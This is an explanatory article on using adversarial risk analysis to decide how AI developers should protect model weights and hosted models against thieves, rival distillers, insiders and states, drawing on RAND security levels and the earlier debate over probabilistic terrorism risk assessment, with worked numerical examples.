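# Adversarial risk analysis for AI misuse and model security decisions

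## What is being decided, and who are the attackers?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for making decisions when an opponent is making them too. The analyst advises the defender and tries to forecast what the attacker will do. Here the defender is a company that develops AI models, and the attacker is anyone who might steal a model or use it to do harm.

The company has to decide how much to spend on protection. The right amount is hard to work out because attackers will see the defence, or guess at it, and respond. If the company hardens its servers, a spy may try to bribe an engineer instead. Some attackers will target a different company, and some will give up. The value of a defence therefore depends partly on which attacks it stops and partly on what the attackers do instead.

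### Three decisions

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights* cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and points out that a thief would need little beyond the weights to use a model. The thief would need computing power, which the report puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights and which the weights may partly reveal.

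A developer cannot undo a theft of its model's weights. This has already happened once or twice, depending on how one counts. RAND pointed to leaks of leading models from Meta and France's Mistral, which neither developer could reverse. Developers also have to spend money on defenses early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting. A developer must plan these years ahead, so a company that starts today has to guess what attackers it will face in 2028 or 2029.

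The developer must separately decide how to release the model, and has roughly four options. It can withhold the model and use it only in-house. It can host the model, so that customers send requests to its servers without getting access to the weights. It can give selected defenders access before everyone else, so they have time to fix weaknesses. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release.

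These options differ mostly in how much the developer can take back. A company can switch off a hosted service, but it cannot recall a download, and once it publishes a model, it no longer has a reason to guard its own copies of the weights. Developers often publish on limited evidence. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, checking them against four evaluation practices designed for such models. One family met all four, and most met none.

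Restricted access can fail too. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened its Mythos Preview model to a limited group under its Project Glasswing programme. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the model the same day through a contractor's access.

The last of the three decisions is which safeguards to put on a hosted model. Mistakes here are the easiest to correct, because a developer who sets a filter too loosely can tighten it the next week, though an attacker may already have got what they wanted by then. Anthropic distinguishes deployment measures, which target misuse, from security controls, which target theft of the weights. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations automatically as they happen, and reviewing usage afterwards. In its report on one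 set of these safeguards, Anthropic expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and planned to keep checking whether the safeguards were still adequate.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Lone users are the attackers that developers have thought about most. They want the model to supply a skill they lack, and they usually get access as customers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes how the Forum's members decide when a model's hacking ability calls for extra safeguards. Almost all of their thresholds concern help to people with little expertise, and the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups. Those groups may gain less from the tools at first, but the Forum acknowledges that they may also be able to do the greatest harm.

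Criminal groups are easier to reason about than most attackers because they mostly want money, so a target is unattractive to them if breaking in costs more than it pays. They have more skill and patience than a lone user, and they can either misuse a hosted model or steal weights to sell.

Rival firms want a model's capability without paying for the research, and they may not need its weights to get it. They can use distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of requests and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six China-based AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer worried about rivals therefore has to consider misuse of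 its hosted service as well as theft of its weights.

Insiders may act out of resentment, for money or for a cause, but they differ from other attackers in that they start with access. Developers have been unsure how much insider risk to guard against. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The company has since moved the other way. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version of the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry extend that protection to cover everyone up to the chief executive.

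States have the widest range of aims. Thiergart and colleagues argue that once AI systems can automate AI research, governments will have strong reasons to acquire those systems or to keep rivals from having them. States might therefore attempt sabotage as well as theft. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence services.

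The categories overlap. A state can recruit an insider or work through a company, and a thief who has no use for what he stole can sell it to someone who can use it.

### RAND's capacity classes and security levels

RAND's researchers compare these very different attackers on a single scale of resources. They classify operations rather than groups, so the same hacking group can fall into a lower class when it makes little effort and a higher one when it cares about the target. Each of the five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacks that a system at that level should withstand.

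| Class | Roughly what the operation has | Who runs such operations | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely thwart most |
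| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state backing | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most |
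| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

The promise in the last row is noticeably weaker than those in the other rows. Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees are in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 includes both sets of measures.

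RAND attached example measures to each level. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 staff can reach them only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer keeps two independent layers of security. SL4 has four layers, plus hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 has eight, and outside of production use it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 the researchers judged SL5 unachievable. The experts they interviewed agreed about the lower levels but differed widely on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

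The researchers also scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. It also assumes the victim has ordinary, SL1-style defences, unless the method targets a particular defence. The scores are fine for drawing up a checklist but less useful for predicting how attackers will react to a new defence, because their willingness is one of the things the defence is supposed to change.

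Each score is also for a single operation, and attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repeated attempts can cost states less than outsiders might expect. A way into a web browser costs $500,000 to develop, but an intelligence agency may already have one and can reuse it for little extra cost.

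RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scheme but keeps its five capacity classes. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds ISL1 to ISL5 for research know-how, which is harder to guard because someone can give it away in a conversation. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is turning the top level into detailed requirements. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

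The leading labs are some way from that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. If they are right, the companies can more or less keep out criminals but cannot reliably keep out governments. The evidence is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it fits the hiring from intelligence agencies.

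None of this determines which security level a developer should choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say explicitly that their framework describes what it would take to protect a given asset against a given class of attacker, if a developer wants to do so. They leave the developer to decide whether that protection is worthwhile, and developers do weigh such trade-offs in written arguments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends only level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, even though it thinks well-resourced states might want these models, partly because higher levels would hold back innovation too much for the harm at stake. For models that automate AI research, it recommends level 4 and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

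### Utility, priors and updating

Decision analysts use numbers to make this kind of trade-off. Suppose a woman can leave her $500 bicycle on the street outside the station or pay $15 for a guarded garage. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good or bad it is for her. We can measure utility in dollars here, though losing the bike might be worse for her than losing $500 if she needs it for work.

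She thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief is on the street today. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before looking further. If there is a thief, she thinks the bike has a 20% chance of being stolen. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so parking on the street has an expected utility of 0.10 × 0.20 × (−$500) = −$10. The garage's is −$15, so she picks the street.

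Then she sees a cut lock on the pavement. She reckons she would see one 60% of the time if a thief were about and 10% of the time if not. Bayes' rule tells her how far to revise her prior:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

This revision is Bayesian updating. With a 40% chance of a thief, the street now comes to −$40, and she pays for the garage.

Her 20% doesn't account for the thief looking at her lock before choosing a bike. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst gives the theft a probability, as for a flood, and multiplies it by the loss. A game theorist treats the thief as a second player and looks for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), the analyst works only for the cyclist, puts probabilities on what the thief wants, believes and can do, and uses them to forecast how likely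 a theft is under each lock she might buy.

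## What goes wrong when an attack is given a fixed probability?

The cyclist put the chance of theft at 20%, whichever lock she might buy. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in its simplest form, treats an attack the same way. Engineers developed the method for machines, where it works well. The US government later applied it to terrorism, and risk analysts argued for several years about whether that made sense.

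### Event trees and the risk formula

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for systems such as nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where smaller failures happen often enough to measure but disasters do not. They break a possible disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates.

The usual tool is an event tree. It starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches wherever things could go more than one way. The analyst gives each branch a probability, assuming that everything earlier on its path has happened, so the probabilities at each split add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and the analyst writes its consequence at the end of the path.

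Suppose the grid supply to a data centre fails about once in ten years, and the backup generator fails to start 2% of the time. The chance of a blackout in a given year is roughly 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If a blackout costs $5 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A second generator that is equally reliable and fails independently of the first would cut this to $200, so it is worth buying for anything under $9,800 a year.

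This works because buying a generator doesn't affect the grid, and storms are no more likely to hit data centres that have only one. Engineers can also test a generator hundreds of times to find out how often it fails, and the next test will be much like the last. NASA's assessment of the Space Shuttle had 5,000 trees of this kind, with two million branches in total, according to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*.

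For terrorism, analysts often shorten the tree to a formula with three terms:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

Risk can be calculated as P(A) × P(S|A) × C. P(A), the threat, is the probability of an attack. P(S|A), the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens. C is the consequence of a successful attack, in deaths or dollars. If a port has a 5% chance of an attack this year, the attack would succeed 40% of the time, and a successful attack would cost $10 million, the risk is 0.05 × 0.40 × $10 million = $200,000. Some researchers now model AI misuse in much the same way.

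Ezell and colleagues defend the formula, but they accept that P(A), the probability of an attack, is the hardest term to estimate. Analysts can't repeat a terrorist group's decision under the same conditions to measure how often it attacks.

### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the first in 2006, covering 27 natural pathogens and an engineered strain of drug-resistant anthrax. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for each step of an attack, including which target and pathogen the terrorists would choose and whether they would obtain the pathogen. Computer models estimated the casualties. DHS then ranked the 28 pathogens by risk, to help decide where to spend money on defence.

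DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its biological threat risk assessment. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the review committee objected that DHS had modelled terrorists' deliberate choices as random events, as if the choice of a pathogen were like the failure of a pump. In an earlier draft, it had written more sharply that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed this and several other problems.

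Five committee members took the argument to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the DHS method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying the two probabilities and the expected deaths together would have produced a tiny number, and the experts would have dismissed the threat.

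This comparison is weaker than it looks. Multiplying small probabilities correctly gives the chance of one particular plot, and in early 2001 the chance of any one plot probably was small. An analyst gets the total risk by adding up the probabilities of all the plots. The method goes wrong if the experts assign those probabilities as though terrorists picked plots at random, when terrorists would concentrate on whatever looked most likely to work.

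DHS thought its experts had avoided this mistake. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent opponent. By its account, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. DHS also said that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. That is mildly reassuring about the arithmetic, but both analyses could still be wrong about terrorists.

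Neither side was neutral. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, was promoting his own model as a replacement, and Steven Bennett, who ran the DHS assessment, co-wrote the 2010 paper defending PRA.

Ezell and colleagues had a good argument for keeping some kind of number. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had in mind a 65% chance, but State Department officials took the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An agency that refuses to put a probability on an attack still has to guess how likely it is, but nobody can see the guess.

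### Brown and Cox's objections

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) made the most forceful criticism of PRA. Gerald Brown had sat on the review committee. The paper does not separate three claims that call for different remedies: attackers may read the defender's risk estimates, they respond to defences, and they know things the defender does not.

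**Attackers may read the risk estimates.** Suppose government experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist sees the ranking. He rules out the top two because the government is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. The ranking is wrong once he has seen it, because the two attacks the experts called most likely now have no chance of happening.

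A less confident terrorist might pick whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. The experts would then always be right, even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Both stories depend on the terrorist seeing the analysis, and DHS classified its 2006 assessment. Secrecy helps only partly, since an attacker can often work out the defender's priorities from what the defender buys. It also isn't always the best policy, because revealing strong countermeasures can deter attackers, as Brown and Cox point out. The committee, however, thought some abilities to limit the damage from an attack were worth hiding. Whether to publish a risk estimate is therefore a separate decision, and AI developers face it too. Anyone planning to steal a model can read RAND's scores for the 38 attack methods.

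**Attackers respond to defences.** A terrorist who finds a port well guarded can attack another port or wait. Waiting causes a subtle problem for the formula. Brown and Cox illustrate it with an attacker who checks his chance of success each day and strikes only if it is above a threshold.

Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The port and its guards are identical in both cases, but the "vulnerability" differs by 20 percentage points because it partly measures the attacker's patience, which an analyst who inspects only the port will miss.

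**Attackers know things the defender does not.** This claim is the most interesting of the three because it holds even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis and ignores the defences. Brown and Cox give two examples.

In one example, a terrorist who cares only about whether an attack succeeds has the resources for only one of two attacks. Everyone agrees that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

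On those facts, he will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the terrorist can do some research first and find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it would, and he goes ahead. There is a 40% chance he learns that it wouldn't, and he tries A instead, which succeeds 30% of the time. Now heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both saves more:

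0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The terrorist might also be able to research both attacks. Brown and Cox assume he would then choose A if both would work and stay at home if neither would. Their figures imply the following expected deaths in each case.

| Defence | He learns nothing new | He learns whether B would work | He learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
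| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker can find out, which the original 30% and 60% don't show. The chance of an attack on A could be 0, 30% or 40%, depending on the column, and each figure fits everything the defender knows. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender in this position choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is light protection, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths.

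The numbers also don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks. Attackers with better information may attack less often and still do more harm. Here, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because the attacker sometimes discovers that neither attack would work and calls it off. But every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so expected deaths with no defence rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

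The other example uses a record of past attacks. The defender knows only the totals, shown in the top row of this table. The attackers also know which of their people carried out each attack.

| Who attacked | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

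The defender can strengthen defences against only one type of attack. Elite and ordinary members both do better at B than at A, but A looks about four times as dangerous in the totals, only because elite members carried out most of the A attacks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who relied on the totals would wrongly see pushing attackers from A to B as a good outcome.

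If the defender paid to strengthen A and every attacker switched to B with these success rates, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%.

Elite members in the example chose A 1,000 times out of 1,011, even though they were nearly twice as likely to succeed at B. They must have had some reason, perhaps that A does more damage or that good openings for B are rare. Many of them might therefore not switch to B, and the 91% success rate for B comes from only eleven attacks, so the jump to 49% is close to a worst case. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in a reply to critics, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, but a toy example cannot show how often real defenders would be misled this way.

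### Making the probability depend on the defence

Defenders of PRA make the strong reply that a probability expresses what someone believes given what they know, whether the subject is a pump or a terrorist, and should change when the facts change. Ezell and colleagues say that analysts should start from current defences and reassess the chance of an attack whenever those defences change. They cite analysts who looked at fitting airliners with countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles and judged that the countermeasures would strongly deter terrorists from trying to use such missiles at all.

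Nothing in the mathematics of PRA stops an analyst from doing this. Write *d* for the defence and *a* for an attack. The analyst replaces the fixed probability with p(a|d), the probability of attack *a* if the defender chooses *d*, and adds up over the possible attacks:

Risk of *d* = sum over *a* of p(a|d) × P(success | a, d) × C(a, d)

Ezell and colleagues describe a tree that deals with attackers who respond to defences. The defender makes a choice, and the attacker's response is an uncertain event that depends on it. They list this tree as one of four reasonable ways to draw the problem.

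The reply also answers the objection about attackers' private information better than Brown and Cox allow. The defender needs only her own probabilities, which can reflect her uncertainty about what the attacker knows just as they reflect any other uncertainty. This holds even if, as Brown and Cox argue, she may be unable to work out the attacker's probabilities because analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have.

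In the example of attacks A and B, if the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the terrorist can test B beforehand (ignoring the case where he can test both), heavy protection against B leads to an average of 120,000 expected deaths and light protection against both leads to 132,000. She should therefore protect heavily against B. Light protection is better only if she thinks the chance is above 62.5%. Under Brown and Cox's worst-case rule, she would protect lightly even if she thought the chance was 1%. That seems too cautious, although she doesn't have to estimate the chance to use the rule.

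The formula is a correct rule of probability, but it can give the wrong answer if she estimates the threat and the vulnerability separately, because the attacker's knowledge affects both. With a 50% chance of testing, the terrorist attacks B 80% of the time, and those attacks succeed 75% of the time because he sometimes knows in advance that B will work. The chance of a successful attack on B is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. An analyst who kept the original 60% success rate would multiply 0.8 by 0.6 and get 48%.

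So a good enough analyst can answer most of these objections to PRA, but someone then has to supply p(a|d) for every defence under consideration.

Analysts could ask experts how likely an attack with each pathogen is under each set of defences, but this soon becomes impractical. If a government can buy or decline each of ten protective measures, there are 1,024 combinations. For 28 pathogens, that makes 28,672 probabilities. Experts would also have little evidence to base them on, since nobody has seen how terrorists respond to a defence that doesn't exist yet. Ezell and colleagues add that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have even noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing officials the risk from before the change alongside the revised estimate.

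DHS had said that its analysts already took terrorists' reasoning into account when they gave their probabilities. Perhaps they did, but an analyst who does this in her head is using an informal model of the attacker that nobody else can check. If she says that a vaccine would cut the chance of an anthrax attack from 10% to 4%, a colleague can't tell whether she thinks the terrorists would give up or move on to smallpox. The vaccine is worth far more if they would give up.

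### A model in which the attacker chooses

Another way to get the probability is to model the attacker's decision explicitly. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) do this for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, using what they call a defender–attacker–defender model. The defender first decides what to invest in, the attacker then makes his decisions during the attack, and the defender responds afterwards. The model still includes chance, since the attacker may bungle the attack, the defender may not detect it, and the number of casualties is uncertain. The main change from an event tree is that it treats the attacker's steps as choices made to serve his aims.

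The three authors, all then at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested the model on an example with numbers made up for illustration. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell said that treating attackers' decisions as random hazards can produce a different ranking of risks and may underestimate the total risk. The authors would still use PRA to estimate what attackers are capable of, how vulnerable the targets are and how much damage an attack would do.

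Suppose a terrorist is certain to release one of two pathogens. Pathogen X would kill 10,000 people and pathogen Y 8,000, but a vaccine against X would cut its deaths to 1,000. Experts using an event tree might give each pathogen a fixed 50% chance, whereas in a model where the attacker chooses, he picks whichever he thinks will kill more people.

| How the terrorist picks a pathogen | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths with the vaccine | Lives saved |
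|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50% chance of each | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Picks the deadlier one, and knows which it is | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Picks Y either way, wrongly thinking it deadlier | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The event tree ignores that the well-informed attacker in the second row switches to Y, so it understates the danger he poses and estimates the vaccine's value at more than double what it is against him. It understates the danger partly because it uses an average, which can never be higher than the largest number in it. An attacker who always finds the most damaging option will therefore look at least as dangerous as one who picks at random from the same list. Parnell's finding that event trees may underestimate risk is expected under these assumptions, so it isn't evidence about how real terrorists behave.

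The review committee had recommended similar models. In one, the defender picks the investments that minimise the worst damage an attacker could do after seeing those investments. The committee admitted that this was very conservative but defended it as good management.

DHS objected that it was unrealistic to assume terrorists would make the choices that kill the most people. A biological attack has many steps, and it is often far from obvious which choices those are. The US government couldn't always predict them, even after a decade of building models. Terrorists would probably know less, and they might have other aims. DHS argued that a model of their choices would need "perceived consequences", meaning the results that the terrorists themselves expect.

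In the bottom row of the table, the terrorist wrongly believes that Y is deadlier, so he would not have used X anyway and the vaccine saves nobody. An official deciding whether to buy the vaccine would need to know what the terrorist believes about the two pathogens, but DHS said that it had no such data.

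## How does adversarial risk analysis forecast an attacker's choice?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) treats an attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain, so an analyst can use it even without data on what the attacker believes. She judges how likely each possible set of aims and beliefs is, and works out what he would choose under each. Her forecast gives each choice the total probability of the sets that lead to it.

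Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, with counterterrorism and competition between companies in mind. Kadane and Larkey, and also Raiffa, had already proposed in 1982 that a player should put probabilities on the opponent's moves and choose the best reply. But nobody had a formal procedure for finding those probabilities, according to Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*.

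### Three kinds of uncertainty

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty a defender faces. One is aleatory uncertainty, or chance in how things turn out. Even if the cyclist outside the station knew that a thief was about to attack her lock, she couldn't be sure whether it would hold. Ordinary risk assessment deals with this kind of uncertainty well.

She also doesn't know what the bike is worth to him, what tools he has or how strong he thinks her lock is. Her ignorance of these facts about the thief is epistemic uncertainty.

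She also doesn't know how he decides. He might compare every bike in the rack or take the first one he sees. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty". It is easy to overlook, because an analyst who builds a single model of how the attacker thinks has already assumed that the model is right.

### When the attacker sees the defence

In the simplest version of ARA, the defender chooses a defence *d*, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack *a*, and chance then settles the outcome *s*. This is the sequential defend–attack model. If the defender could read the attacker's mind, she would calculate his expected utility for each attack:

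Attacker's expected utility of *a* against *d* = sum over *s* of u_A(d, a, s) × p_A(s|d, a)

The attacker assigns a value, u_A, to each possible outcome of an attack and a probability, p_A, to that outcome happening. He multiplies the two for each outcome, adds the results, and chooses the attack with the highest total.

Wang and Neil (2021) give a small example in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*. An organisation can pay 100 to protect some information, and it loses 200 if an attack succeeds. An attack costs the attacker 100 and is worth 200 to him if it succeeds. Attacks succeed 80% of the time without protection and 20% with it.

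Without protection, the attacker expects to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60, so he attacks. With protection he expects to lose 60, so he stays away. The organisation therefore loses 160 on average if it does nothing and 100 if it pays for protection, so it should pay.

An analyst who assumed a fixed 50% chance of attack would have advised against buying protection. By her estimate, it would cut the average loss from 80 to 20, saving 60 at a cost of 100. A fixed probability would have to be above 83% to make protection worth buying. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which provides most of the benefit here.

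Real defenders don't know u_A or p_A. In ARA, the analyst replaces them with random quantities, which statisticians write as U_A and P_A. The attacker isn't behaving randomly. The randomness stands for what the defender doesn't know about him. The forecast is then:

p(a|d) = the probability that *a* has the highest sum over *s* of U_A(d, a, s) × P_A(s|d, a)

Suppose the organisation in the example is unsure how much the attacker values success and how likely he thinks he is to succeed. A computer might draw these five attackers from the organisation's ranges for both quantities. The numbers are invented, and each attacker still pays 100 to attack.

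| Simulated attacker | Value of success to him | Chance he gives himself, unprotected | Chance he gives himself, protected | Expected gain, unprotected | Expected gain, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 90% | 30% | 35 | −55 |
| 2 | 300 | 70% | 20% | 110 | −40 |
| 3 | 90 | 80% | 10% | −28 | −91 |
| 4 | 500 | 60% | 30% | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 80% | 20% | 60 | −60 |

Four of the five attack if there is no protection, and only the fourth attacks if there is. The forecast is therefore an 80% chance of an attack without protection and a 20% chance with it.

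The defender now uses her own values and probabilities, u_D and p_D, to choose the defence with the highest expected utility:

Defender's expected utility of *d* = sum over *a* of p(a|d) × [sum over *s* of u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s|d, a)]

If she still thinks attacks succeed 80% of the time without protection and 20% with it, her average loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128 without protection and 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 108 with it. She should still buy the protection, but it now saves her 20 instead of 60. If she is right that the chance of an attack on the unprotected system is 80%, protection remains worthwhile until the chance of an attack on the protected system passes 70%, so her 20% forecast for the protected system can be quite wrong without changing the right decision.

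Paté-Cornell and Guikema had earlier suggested a simpler method, in which the analyst makes a single best guess at the attacker's values and beliefs and then gives each attack a probability proportional to its expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always pick the best attack, not just pick it more often than the others. That is correct for a perfect maximiser, but real attackers make mistakes, and a defender who expects mistakes has to include them in her model of the attacker's reasoning.

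### The calculation step by step

Analysts usually do the calculation by Monte Carlo simulation, which makes many random draws and counts or averages the results. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, present it in two parts, one for the forecast and one for the defender's choice. The whole procedure for an attacker who sees the defence is as follows.

1. List the possible defences, attacks and outcomes.
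2. For each thing you don't know about the attacker, such as the value he puts on success, choose a probability distribution.
3. Draw one value from each distribution. Together they make one simulated attacker.
4. For each defence, work out this attacker's expected utility for every attack, including no attack, and record which is best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose attack *a* against defence *d* is p(a|d).
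6. For each defence, draw an attack from the forecast and then an outcome from your own probabilities, and record how good the result is for you. Repeat this many times and take the average.
7. Choose the defence with the highest average.

In this procedure, experts describe the terrorists and the effect of each protective measure on an attack once, and a computer works out the rest. This spares them 28,672 separate judgements, one for each of 28 pathogens under every combination of ten measures. With 1,000 simulated terrorists, the computer must calculate about 29 million expected utilities, which is manageable if each is a simple sum.

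Calculating the attacker's expected utility often takes a separate simulation rather than a simple sum. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) describes how quickly the computation grows when decisions have several parts and outcomes are not limited to success or failure, and proposes an approximate method. Wang and Neil use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, partly because a defender can update them as she observes new attacks.

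The number of draws limits how precise the forecast can be. With 1,000 simulated attackers, a forecast of 20% is usually within about 2.5 percentage points of the result with unlimited draws. But more draws cannot correct a bad distribution in step 2. If the analyst's ranges are too narrow, an attack may not be the best choice in any draw, and she will give it a probability of zero when it should be 5%.

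Step 6 can also go wrong if the attacker knows something about his chances, like the terrorist who tests attack B before using it. To avoid this, the analyst can draw the outcome together with the particular simulated attacker who chose the attack.

### When the attacker can't see the defence

Attackers often have to guess what the defence is. Rios and Rios Insua consider an example in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must decide whether to put undercover marshals on every American flight, and terrorists won't know its decision before they try a hijacking. The researchers score the results for DHS from 0 to 100.

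| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 | 10% |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 | 80% |

If *q* is the chance of an attempt, the expected utility is 80 − 8*q* with the marshals and 100 − 72*q* without them. The marshals are therefore worth having if *q* is above about 31%.

To estimate *q*, DHS has to know what the terrorist expects it to do. Suppose he values a successful hijacking at 80, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at 30. Suppose also that he thinks he would succeed 20% of the time against marshals and 80% of the time without them. (All these numbers fall within the ranges that Rios and Rios Insua use for their main type of terrorist.) He will try a hijacking if he thinks the chance of marshals is below about 71%.

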